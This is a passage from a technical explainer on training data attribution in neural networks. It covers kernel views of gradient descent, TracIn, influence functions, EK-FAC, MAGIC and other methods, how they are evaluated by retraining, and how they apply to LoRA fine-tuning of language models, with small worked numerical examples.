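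The shrinking errors now appear in the kernel instead of the coefficients. The gradient of a log-probability contains the same difference that determines the error signal in the last layer, so an image that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence adds very little to the kernel.

Making the kernel symmetric requires tagging the inputs, because the training gradient comes from the start of each step and the test gradient from the whole step. Bell and colleagues tag every input as training or test data, and the tag determines where to take its gradient. With such tags, one could also multiply each training gradient by its loss derivative and get a valid kernel for any loss. Whether the trained network counts as a kernel machine therefore depends partly on whether the kernel may use these tags, which is a reason not to read much into the term.

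The exact kernel is not unique either. Bell and colleagues point out that a different path between the same two sets of weights, such as changing one weight at a time, gives the same output. In the small network, the straight line assigns +0.58 to the output layer and −0.52 to the hidden layer. Changing the output layer first and then the hidden layer assigns +0.60 and −0.54. When a batch has several examples, the credit each one gets can also change with the path.

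Bell and colleagues tested the formula on two networks, each trained on its whole dataset at every step. The first had one hidden ReLU layer and separated three clouds of 1,000 points each in 100 dimensions. With 100 integration points per step, the kernel machine reproduced the network's output to within machine precision. The second was a convolutional network trained on MNIST. With one integration point per step, which corresponds to the finite-step version of Domingos's formula, the kernel's predictions clearly differed from the network's. Ten points brought them closer, and 200 gave a close match. Bell and colleagues show these results as plots without giving numerical values for the errors, and they don't report how long the computations took.

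The algorithm stores the weights at every training step and needs the gradient of every training example at each step. For 60,000 images and a run of 1,000 full-batch steps, that would be 60 million sets of gradients, each covering all ten classes. Every test image would add another 200,000. Storing the weights of a billion-weight language model at 4 bytes each for 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes. Checkpoint-based scores need less storage and computation because they use only a few saved sets of weights, but they are no longer exact.

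### Fixed kernels and learned representations

In *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”* (2020), an interview published by the University of Washington's Allen School, Domingos concluded from his theorem that gradient descent only memorises the training examples and compares new ones with them. He added that "there is not much representation learning going on inside these networks". Representation learning means that hidden layers learn to compute features that suit the task, such as curves or parts of animals, without an engineer specifying them. Domingos also said that "a theorem is a theorem", in response to the resistance he expected from some researchers.

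The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In the last layer, the tangent kernel is the dot product of two hidden vectors. If training makes the hidden vectors of all antelopes more alike, the kernel between antelopes grows, and the theorem still holds with the new kernel. It would also hold if the hidden vectors never changed. Whether a network has learned a representation depends on how much its kernel changes during training, which the theorem does not determine.

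In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the tangent kernel stays almost constant throughout training in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. This fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the gradients at initialisation, while the path kernel adds up the gradients' inner products along the whole training path. Some papers also use the name "neural tangent kernel" for a kernel that changes during training.

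A forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, explains why the hidden units stay the same. In a layer of N units, each unit's connection to the output is about 1/√N in size, so a training step that changes the output by a moderate amount changes each unit by only about 1/√N. With 10,000 units, each unit changes by around a hundredth as much as the output. The output can still move because these small changes add up. In the limit of infinite width, the network only learns how to combine the random features it started with. In the comments, a critic objected that combinations of units might change even if single units do not. The author conceded that some combinations do, but argued that this allows very little transfer to new tasks.

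The networks tested in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) did not behave like this. If practical networks did, Domingos would be largely right about representation learning. Fort and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet20 normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some time, then froze its tangent kernel and continued training a linear approximation with that kernel. Within three to four passes through the data, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three, and after 15% to 45% of the training time it matched the fully trained network. The architecture was the same throughout, so these gains came from training. Fort and colleagues found similar results with other architectures.

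Calder's results in *Gradient Kernel Regression* (2021) are closer to what Domingos's claim would suggest. He computed gradients from a small convolutional network at various stages of training and used their similarities to fit a regression. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, the regression reached 99% accuracy using gradients from the network's random starting weights, and the trained network did no better. For telling birds from cats in CIFAR-10, the regression outperformed the network, and the random starting weights gave the best result. Calder considers it plausible that the kernel's success comes entirely from the architecture.

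However, only the last layers were random in the bird and cat experiment. Their inputs came from ResNet-50, a network already trained on millions of images, so the regression could use features from that training. The digit task is a fairer test, but telling a 1 from a 7 is easy. A comment under the forum post cites a study in which the accuracy gap between a fixed kernel and a trained network grew with the difficulty of the task. The fixed kernel's accuracy was 0.5% lower on MNIST, 13% lower on CIFAR and 18% lower on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

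Courtois and colleagues partly agree with Domingos, but for a different reason. They trained a network to fill in the outlines of shapes, and its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 99.80%. The overlap fell to 51% on a more convoluted shape than those in the training set. A short algorithm that counts boundary crossings from left to right would solve every case, so the network had evidently not learned it. They take this as evidence that the network compares new shapes with known ones and fails when the new shapes are too different.

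But another of their experiments suggests that such failures are not inevitable. They built a network whose structure matches the algorithm and trained it on a one-dimensional version of the task, using lines with ten boundary points. It then filled in lines with twenty boundary points almost perfectly, with an error of 10⁻⁷. The network had to be wide enough, and small changes to its architecture made it fail. A kernel formula can describe both a network that has found the algorithm and one that has not, so it cannot explain why only the first extrapolates.

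Bell and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their exact version of the theorem. They found that the kernel values did not follow the ordinary distance between points. They write that most contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. In their view, the network mainly learns to transform its input space, using many examples together, and only a trivial calculation remains.

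Part of the disagreement is about words. In the interview, Domingos says one advantage of deep networks is that they can bring distant examples together into the same region, which many researchers would call learning a representation. In his slides, he also allows a kernel to be "predefined or learned". Guo and colleagues describe a finite network's kernel as dependent on the data, but also repeat the view that gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes. That last claim is true of any model with a fixed set of weights, including one that learns to detect antelopes.

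Even when a network has clearly learned its task, we may not be able to tell from the kernel how it does it. Courtois and colleagues trained a network on sequences of 64 numbers in which exactly two were 1 and the rest 0. The network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the two ones, and it was right for all 2,016 possible inputs. Each input's nearest neighbours under the normalised tangent kernel were sequences that shared exactly one of its two positions with a 1, but Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from these similarities how the network separated the classes.

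## Estimating influence without a training record, and testing it by removal

The dual form needs the keys and error signals from training, and the exact path kernel needs the weights at every step. Someone explaining a finished model usually has neither, and may have only the training data, the final weights and perhaps a few saved checkpoints. Several methods estimate a training example's influence from these, but "influence" can mean two different things.

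### Contribution and removal effect

In the three-example layer, the first output for q = (2, 1) is 0.375, and the first example contributes +1 to it. If we train again without this example, the output falls only to 0, rather than to −0.625, because the later error signals change. In the original run, the first step raised the first output for x₂ to 0.5, above its target of 0. The second step therefore lowered it, and the third step partly reversed that change. Without the first step, the first output is already on target for x₂ and x₃, so their contributions of −0.75 and +0.125 also become 0.

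| Example left out | Its contribution to the first output | First output after retraining | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | 0 | −0.375 |
| x₂ | −0.75 | 1 | +0.625 |
| x₃ | +0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The contributions add up to the output, 0.375. The removal effects add up to +0.125, although removing all three examples together would lower the output by 0.375. The contribution and the removal effect have the same size only for x₃, because no step came after it.

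For longer runs, Deng and colleagues use a formula that connects the two quantities under plain gradient descent. Write ℓ(x; w) for the loss on example x at weights w, and H_s for the Hessian of the batch loss at step s. If x drops out of step t, the final loss on a test example q rises by approximately

η_t ∇ℓ(q; w_T) · (I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(t+1) H_(t+1)) ∇ℓ(x; w_t).

Each factor in brackets describes how one later step alters the disturbance. In the small layer, the step on x₁ changes the weights of the first output by (0.5, 0). The step on x₂ turns this change into (0.25, −0.25), and the step on x₃ turns it into (0.25, −0.125). The dot product of this last change with q is 0.375, which is the size of the removal effect. Without the factors, the dot product would be 1, which is the contribution of x₁.

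A contribution describes how an example helped this particular run arrive at its output, and a removal effect describes how the output would have changed without the example. The two can differ completely when the data contain copies. Suppose a layer with a single weight, starting at zero, trains twice on the input 1 with target 1 and η = 1. The first copy contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, because the output is already correct. Leaving out either copy would not change the final output. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses such copies as an argument against removal, since the copies together do influence the model. But someone deciding whether to delete an example needs to know that deleting it would make no difference.

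### TracIn

Garima and colleagues introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the change in the loss on a test example. In its ideal form, a training example's score is the total fall in the test loss over all the steps that used it. If every step uses one example, the scores add up exactly to the fall in the test loss over the whole run. They call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

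Measuring the test loss after every step is impractical, and it requires knowing the test example in advance. TracIn therefore replaces each change by the learning rate times the gradient inner product, divided by the batch size. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved checkpoints w₁ to w_k:

score(x, q) = Σ_i η_i ∇ℓ(x; w_i) · ∇ℓ(q; w_i).

This assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. It requires one gradient per training example at every checkpoint.

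Approximating single steps worked well on a small MNIST classifier, where the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full trace than the last one did, because gradients are small by the end. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint mainly picked out mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one picked out trucks.

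In the best-known experiment, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points. Like the test of representer points on flipped labels, this experiment mostly measures how well a method finds large errors. It does not test whether TracIn matches training examples to the right test inputs.

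According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often save computation by using only the last checkpoint, a method called GradDot. For the first output of the small layer, GradDot gives scores of 0.75, −0.19 and 0.06, while the true contributions are 1, −0.75 and 0.125. The second example looks unimportant because, by the end of training, the layer has almost reached its target for x₂.

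*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out one advantage of checkpoints. TracInCP gives two identical examples the same score, while the ideal version almost always gives them different scores because training used them at different steps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents TracIn as a way to avoid inverting the Hessian, but warns that using few checkpoints may reduce its accuracy. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) compared scores from the single-checkpoint version with the results of retraining small language models and found almost no correlation.

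### Scoring during training

If training has not started yet, one can compute the gradient inner products at every step instead of saving anything. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) applies the Shapley value to a single run in this way. If we approximate each step's effect on a test loss as linear, the effect of any group of examples is the sum of their separate effects, so an example adds the same amount to every group. Its Shapley value, which is its average marginal effect, is therefore the learning rate times its gradient inner product.

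To compute these terms with little computation, a program can run the test example through the network together with the training batch. Backpropagation then provides the layer inputs and raw gradients for every example, and the factored product gives the scores without forming any gradient matrices. According to the paper's abstract, the method's most efficient form adds negligible running time.

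One has to choose the test examples before training, though, and the scores are still contributions, because they do not follow an example's effect through later training steps. The simple formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, for which Ding and colleagues' version, described above, is suited.

### Influence functions and EK-FAC

Influence functions estimate removal effects from the final weights alone. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep networks in 2017. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. If we add ε times the loss on one example x, the minimum moves by some small amount Δw. The gradient must be zero there too, so to first order

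H Δw + ε ∇ℓ(x) = 0, and therefore Δw = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Taking the dot product with the test example's gradient gives the influence on the test loss, which Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, write as

influence = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(x).

Leaving out one of n training examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted rise in test loss is the inner product of the test and training gradients, corrected by H⁻¹ and divided by n. The formula assumes that training has converged to a minimum, that the Hessian H is invertible and that removing one example changes the solution only slightly.

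To show what the correction does, we this time train the small layer to the exact least-squares solution, where the first output for q is 1. The formula uses x · H⁻¹q in place of x · q, where H is the sum of x xᵀ over the three examples. The rows of H are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so H⁻¹q = (1, 0).

| Example | x · q | x · H⁻¹q | Predicted removal effect on the first output | Actual removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
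| x₁ | 2 | 1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 | +0.33 | +1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction shows that x₃ doesn't matter for this query, which the dot product alone would not show. The signs and the ranking are right, but the predicted effects are only a third of the actual effects, because with only three examples, each one strongly affects the solution. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports the same tendency to underestimate when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples, even for logistic regression, and proposes a rescaled version.

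For a large network, the Hessian is far too big to compute. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC replaces it with two much smaller matrices. A is the average of x xᵀ over the layer's inputs, and S is the average of δ δᵀ over its raw gradients. For a single training token and a single test token, the layer's term in the score becomes

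(x_t · A⁻¹ q)(δ_t · S⁻¹ δ).

This is the same factored product with a correction in each dot product. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its raw gradients. EK-FAC keeps the directions that A and S define but directly measures the scale of the gradients along them. This is more accurate, but the score no longer splits exactly into two dot products. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to compute influence functions for large language models.

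### Smaller gradients

Training gradients could be computed once and stored to answer many queries, but storing 16.8 million numbers per example for every layer is too much. LoGra, a method by Choe and colleagues, multiplies the layer's input and its raw gradient each by a small matrix before forming the outer product. If each vector shrinks to 32 numbers, the stored gradient has 1,024. Dot products between the shrunken gradients only approximate the original ones, and the error grows as the projection gets smaller.

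*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues) likewise uses random projections, and averages over several trained models to improve the scores. TrackStar combines projection with an approximate Hessian and a correction for the optimizer. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. They recommend storing gradients for large training sets and many queries, and suggest training and attributing a LoRA adapter instead of the full model to reduce the computing resources needed.

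### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption of a minimum. They give the loss on each training example a weight, which is 1 in the original run, and compute how the final test loss would change with each weight. The calculation goes backwards through training:

1. Start with the derivative of the test loss with respect to the final weights and optimizer state.
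2. Load the preceding state and its batch, and calculate how each example's weight affected the step.
3. Convert the derivative into one with respect to that preceding state.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's effects over all the steps.

For the first output of the small layer after the original three steps, this method gives a derivative of 0.375 with respect to the weight of x₁. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.375, which is the exact removal effect. The derivative includes changes in the later error signals and, under Adam, changes in the scaling of the gradients.

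Storing every state would take too much space, so the program saves a few and recomputes the others. One test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier this took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as training. But MAGIC needs a new backward calculation for every test example, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra computation for each one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by estimating the scores for many predictions from a limited number of backward calculations.

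MAGIC also requires a reproducible training run that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't respond this smoothly. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand are enough to fix this, but the method then cannot estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

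| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Contribution | Checkpoints and training data | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
| In-run scoring | Contribution | Test examples chosen before training | Little beyond training itself |
| EK-FAC | Removal effect | Final weights and training data | Approximating the Hessian, then one gradient per training example |
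| LoGra | Removal effect | Final weights and training data | As for EK-FAC, with much less storage per example |
| MAGIC | Removal effect | A reproducible training run | Three to five training runs per test example |

### Adding up the scores and removing examples

The quickest check on methods that estimate contributions is to add up the scores, much as one can check a training record for missing batches. TracIn's scores should add up to approximately the fall in the test loss, and a large gap may mean there are too few checkpoints. Passing this check does not show that the individual scores are right, because dividing the total equally among all the training examples would also pass. The check does not apply to removal effects, which need not add up to the output.

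The next check is to remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and see how much the behaviour changes. For comparison, one should repeat this with the same number of random examples, and again with the same number of examples that merely resemble the test input. Without the second comparison, one can't tell whether a compute-heavy attribution method found anything that a text search would have missed.

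Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC with random removal on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on these questions by 0.062, whereas removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. They did not compare MAGIC with a simple search for tokens about biology, which might also have done much better than random removal.

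Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did include text searches. Their method, DABGO, uses the symmetry of the gradient inner product. If a step on a training example would change the loss on a test text, a step on the test text should change the loss on the training example by a similar amount. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. A training sample's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Scoring takes two passes through the training data per query but needs no gradients for the training samples. Because the difference is absolute, the score does not show whether a sample made the generated text more or less likely.

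They trained one small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg. To compare the methods, they took a single gradient step on the highest-scored samples and measured the change in the generated text's probability, as a percentage of its original value.

| Method | Wikipedia, top sample | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top sample | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
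| Random samples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, keyword search was nearly as good as DABGO overall and better for the single top sample. TrackStar, which Berdoz and colleagues ran without its query-specific Hessian approximation, was close to random. On the books, where style mattered more than shared words, DABGO had a clear advantage once the comparison included more than a few samples.

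This test adds training on the samples instead of removing them, so Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the model on books from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 samples for each of four generated texts. These samples made up at most 0.6% of the data. On average, the loss on the texts rose more after removing DABGO's selections than after removing those of the other three methods. But four texts are very few. The training samples also overlapped by half, so most of a removed passage remained in neighbouring samples unless the method selected those too.

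### Predicting what retraining will do

Removing only the top examples does not test the rest of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures whether the scores predict the effects of many random removals. For one test example, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by leaving out a different 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the test example.
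3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the examples left out and applying the total to the original loss.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. Researchers usually report the average over many test examples. Because the score uses only ranks, a method that underestimates every effect by a factor of three, as in the small layer, can still score 1.

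The prediction also assumes that removal effects add up, which is reasonable only for small changes. In the original run of the small layer, adding the separate effects of removing x₁ and x₂ gives a predicted rise in the first output from 0.375 to 0.625 when both are left out, but the output would actually fall to 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by leaving out random sets of 1% of the training data. Its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when they left out as much as 20% of the data, because the linear approximation no longer fitted.

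Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 part of this work with their own implementations. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and, for 50 test texts, compared the predictions with results from 400 retrained models.

| Method | Average LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

SOURCE, a compromise between MAGIC and influence functions, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. TrackStar stored only 1,024 numbers per layer component, which probably explains part of its low score.

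### Other seeds and long runs

MAGIC's near-perfect scores apply to what Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. They keep the starting weights and the order of the data fixed in every retraining, so only the removed data can change the result. To find out whether an example matters for models of this kind in general, one has to repeat the attribution with different random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one can average accurate single-model predictions over several seeds, which takes several times as much computation.

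Lee and colleagues found that individual scores may carry over very little from one training run to another. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, half on web text and half on arithmetic, and tested them on problems that combine two operations in an order absent from training. They compared rankings of the same blocks of training text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found correlations between −0.01 and +0.09.

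Long runs were also a problem. For the 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC's derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every backward step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative made the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With twelve subsets each, neither was clearly different from zero. But over 100-step stretches of the larger model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence also ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few training steps remained. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so MAGIC is more likely to work there than in pretraining.

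Results for whole categories of data were more stable across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the highest-impact blocks as in the training data. They were equally overrepresented among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5%, and their average scores were close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. A category with an average score near zero can therefore still be necessary. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly for the format.

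### Influence functions on large models

The weak results for EK-FAC and TrackStar add to earlier doubts about influence functions. A 2021 paper called them "fragile" in deep learning, and Garima and colleagues objected that networks rarely train close enough to a minimum for the formula to apply. In the newer measurements, an LDS of 0.26 leaves most of the variation between retrained models unexplained, and the approximations were not useful on Gemma-2B.

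One reply is that the approximations are at fault. MAGIC also computes an influence function in the original sense, the derivative of the result with respect to an example's weight, and it works almost perfectly on short runs. This supports the idea behind influence functions, but it doesn't help anyone who has only the final weights.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should account for how the same dataset can yield different models, depending on the starting weights and the batches. A method that estimates the average effect over many runs will look poor if we compare it with a single run. This objection to single-run comparisons is fair, and the near-zero agreement between seeds shows how much it could matter. However, scores that estimate an average effect cannot explain why one particular model gave a certain answer.

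In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone without access to the training run instead ask how sensitive the final model is to each training example. Their reference standard is further training from the final weights. This test is easier to run than full retraining, but the final model may be insensitive to an example that shaped it early in training.

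Another reason for caution is that the methods disagree. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models with LoRA on five datasets and compared twelve methods. The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated, and even the rankings from plain gradients and from influence functions agreed poorly over the full training set. They argue that the gradient methods are more similar than this suggests, because the scores from one can often predict which of two training examples the other ranks higher. But their test fits a separate coefficient for every test text, and the coefficient can be negative, so the test also counts a reversed ranking as a successful prediction. They did not retrain the models to check which rankings were right.

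### When the model itself is out of reach

For many commercial models, outsiders cannot obtain even the final weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether a substitute model trained on the same data could be used instead. They calculated TRAK scores on the substitute and measured how well these predicted the results of retraining the original.

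The substitute's architecture mattered more than its size. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, an identical substitute gave an LDS of 0.32, one with a quarter of the parameters gave 0.28, and one with only 1.5% gave 0.21. A standard ResNet-18, which is larger but has a different structure, gave 0.10. For GPT-2, an identical substitute gave 0.17, and DistilGPT2, which has two thirds of the parameters, gave 0.16. Training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs made little difference, so similar outputs evidently do not guarantee similar gradients. This approach still requires access to the training data, which companies rarely publish in full.

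For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, scores from the model before fine-tuning, which had never seen that text, surprisingly had a slightly higher LDS (0.18) than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.16). The two sets of scores were also about equally useful for choosing training data. With either set, fine-tuning on the best-scored 60% gave a lower loss than fine-tuning on a random 60%. Much of what TRAK detected here must therefore be similarity between texts that the model could already represent, just as raw pixels accounted for most of the agreement in the digit classifier. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning takes little compute and shows how much of an attribution depends on what the model learned from the data.

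## Applying the method to fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a much smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or answer medical questions. The dual form suits this stage better than pretraining. W₀ is now the pretrained matrix, so the attention sum Σ_t (x_t · q) e_t covers only the fine-tuning data, and the method doesn't require a record of the pretraining run. If the model has open weights, anyone can download W₀.

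The method does not explain the pretrained matrix W₀, which matters because fine-tuning often draws on what the model already contains. If a few hundred examples teach a model to answer in French, the sum can show which examples pushed it towards French, but most of the vocabulary and grammar come from W₀.

### Changes that come from the layers below

The sum describes one layer, and fine-tuning usually changes many. Let x be the vector that enters the layer in the base model, and x′ the vector that enters it in the tuned model when both process the same text. Write ΔW for the change in the matrix. The layer's output then changes by

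(W₀ + ΔW)x′ − W₀x = ΔW x′ + W₀(x′ − x).

Only the first term is this layer's attention sum. The second is the change in the layer's input caused by fine-tuning the layers below, multiplied by the pretrained matrix.

For example, a layer with two inputs and one output might have base weights W₀ = (1, 2) and receive x = (1, 1), so that its output in the base model is 3. Fine-tuning changes the weights by (0.1, 0.2), and the layers below now send x′ = (1, 1.5). The output rises by 1.4 to 4.4. The attention sum accounts for 0.4 of the rise, and the changed input accounts for 1.0. Someone who read only this layer's attention weights would therefore see the training examples behind less than a third of the change.

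The split is also partly a convention. One could multiply ΔW by the old input x, which gives 0.3, and attribute the remaining 1.1 to the layers below. The two splits differ by 0.1, which is the term ΔW(x′ − x) and arises only because both the weights and the input changed.

Anyone with both models can compute the two terms without a training record, and it makes sense to do so before looking at training examples. In the lowest layer that fine-tuning changed, the second term is zero and the attention sum accounts for the whole change. In higher layers, one can trace x′ − x back to the attention sums of lower layers only approximately, because there are nonlinear functions in between. In full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay further complicates the analysis because it shrinks W₀ along with everything else.

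### LoRA as attention in a small space

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes W₀ and trains two small matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + sBA.

A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scale. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. A usually starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

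B is itself a linear layer, and its input at training event t is A_t x_t, a vector of only r numbers. Its output passes through the factor s, so the raw gradient there is sδ_t. Under plain gradient descent each event therefore adds −ηs δ_t ⊗ (A_t x_t) to B. Since B starts at zero, it ends as the sum of these terms, and the adapter's output for a test query is

sB_T A_T q = −ηs² Σ_t δ_t (A_t x_t) · (A_T q).

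This is attention with keys A_t x_t and query A_T q, both in the low-rank space. It has no initial term, so the adapter's entire output is a sum over fine-tuning events.

The low-rank dot products can differ from the full-width ones. Suppose r = 1, A = (1, 1), and the first training input is x = (1, 0). The first step leaves A unchanged because A's gradient is proportional to B, which is still zero. The query (0, 1) is orthogonal to x, so its attention weight on x would be 0 in full fine-tuning. In the adapter the weight is 1, because A maps both vectors to 1. For the query (1, −1), the weight is 1 in full fine-tuning and 0 in the adapter.

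Higher ranks reduce the discrepancy. If A has independent, normally distributed entries, scaled to preserve squared lengths on average, two orthogonal vectors of length 1 get a typical attention weight of about ±0.25 at rank 16 and ±0.06 at rank 256. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use this property of random projections to prove that LoRA with a large enough rank barely changes the gradient inner products of full fine-tuning. Their definition starts A at zero, while their proof sketch starts B at zero. The argument works either way, but when A starts at zero, the projection acts on the raw gradients instead of the keys.

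At low rank, A can map a training input close to the query even when the two are not close in the original space. Such a match may look like noise to a person reading the list, but it is the actual coefficient of an error signal, so a training example that looks irrelevant can still influence a LoRA model.

A also changes during training. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) derives the tangent kernel of a LoRA layer. Leaving out the scale and the contribution of lower layers, the kernel for output k is

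(A x) · (A x′) + ‖b_k‖² (x · x′),

where x and x′ are now the layer's inputs for two examples and b_k is row k of B. The second part comes from training A and compares the inputs at full width. It is zero at first and grows with B. In the attention sum, this part enters through the query, because A_T contains everything that training has added to A.

AdamW also changes this formula, but correcting for this takes less storage with LoRA. At rank 16, the matrix B of a layer with 4,096 outputs has only 65,536 entries, so it is practical to save AdamW's divisor for each entry at every step.

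### What the record takes up

If the dataset has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and training makes three passes through it, every layer receives 15 million key-value pairs, one per token in each pass. GPT-3's pretraining used 20,000 times as many tokens. The table gives the storage for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, at 2 bytes per number.

| What a program stores | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
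|---|---|---|
| Keys | 123 GB | 0.48 GB |
| Keys and error signals | 246 GB | 123 GB |
| Keys and one number per error signal | 123 GB | 0.51 GB |
| One summed matrix per example | 336 GB | 1.3 GB |
| One summed matrix per data source | 34 MB each | 0.13 MB each |

LoRA shrinks the keys by a factor of 256 but leaves the error signals 4,096 numbers wide, so the complete record only halves. If the researcher knows in advance which output direction u to explain, the program can save the number e_t · u for each event instead of the full error signal. Otherwise, it can sum each example's outer products over all tokens and all three passes during training. This makes the record larger in full fine-tuning, but with LoRA each sum has the shape of B, and 10,000 of them fit into 1.3 GB. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying an example's sum by A_T q gives that example's exact contribution to all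 4,096 outputs. The researcher can no longer trace the contribution to a particular token or pass.

Sums per data source take almost no space, but they show only which source a change came from, such as the forum posts or the textbooks in the mixture. For a model with 200 matrices of this size, the complete record of full fine-tuning would take 49 terabytes. Per-example sums for LoRA would take about 260 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. Because fine-tuning runs are short, repeating the run once the test queries are known is also more realistic than it was for GPT-3.

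### Reading keys and error signals as words

A list of influential tokens does not show what the model learned from each one. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to read some of the stored vectors as words. The paper studies the MLP blocks of transformers, each made of two matrices with a nonlinear function in between. The first matrix expands a vector of width d, typically to 4d, and the second brings it back to d.

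The analysis builds on the logit lens, which takes a vector of width d from inside the model and multiplies it by the final decoding matrix, as if it were the output of the last layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often make sense as a description of the vector. The logit lens works only on vectors of width d, which are the keys in the first MLP matrix and the error signals in the second.

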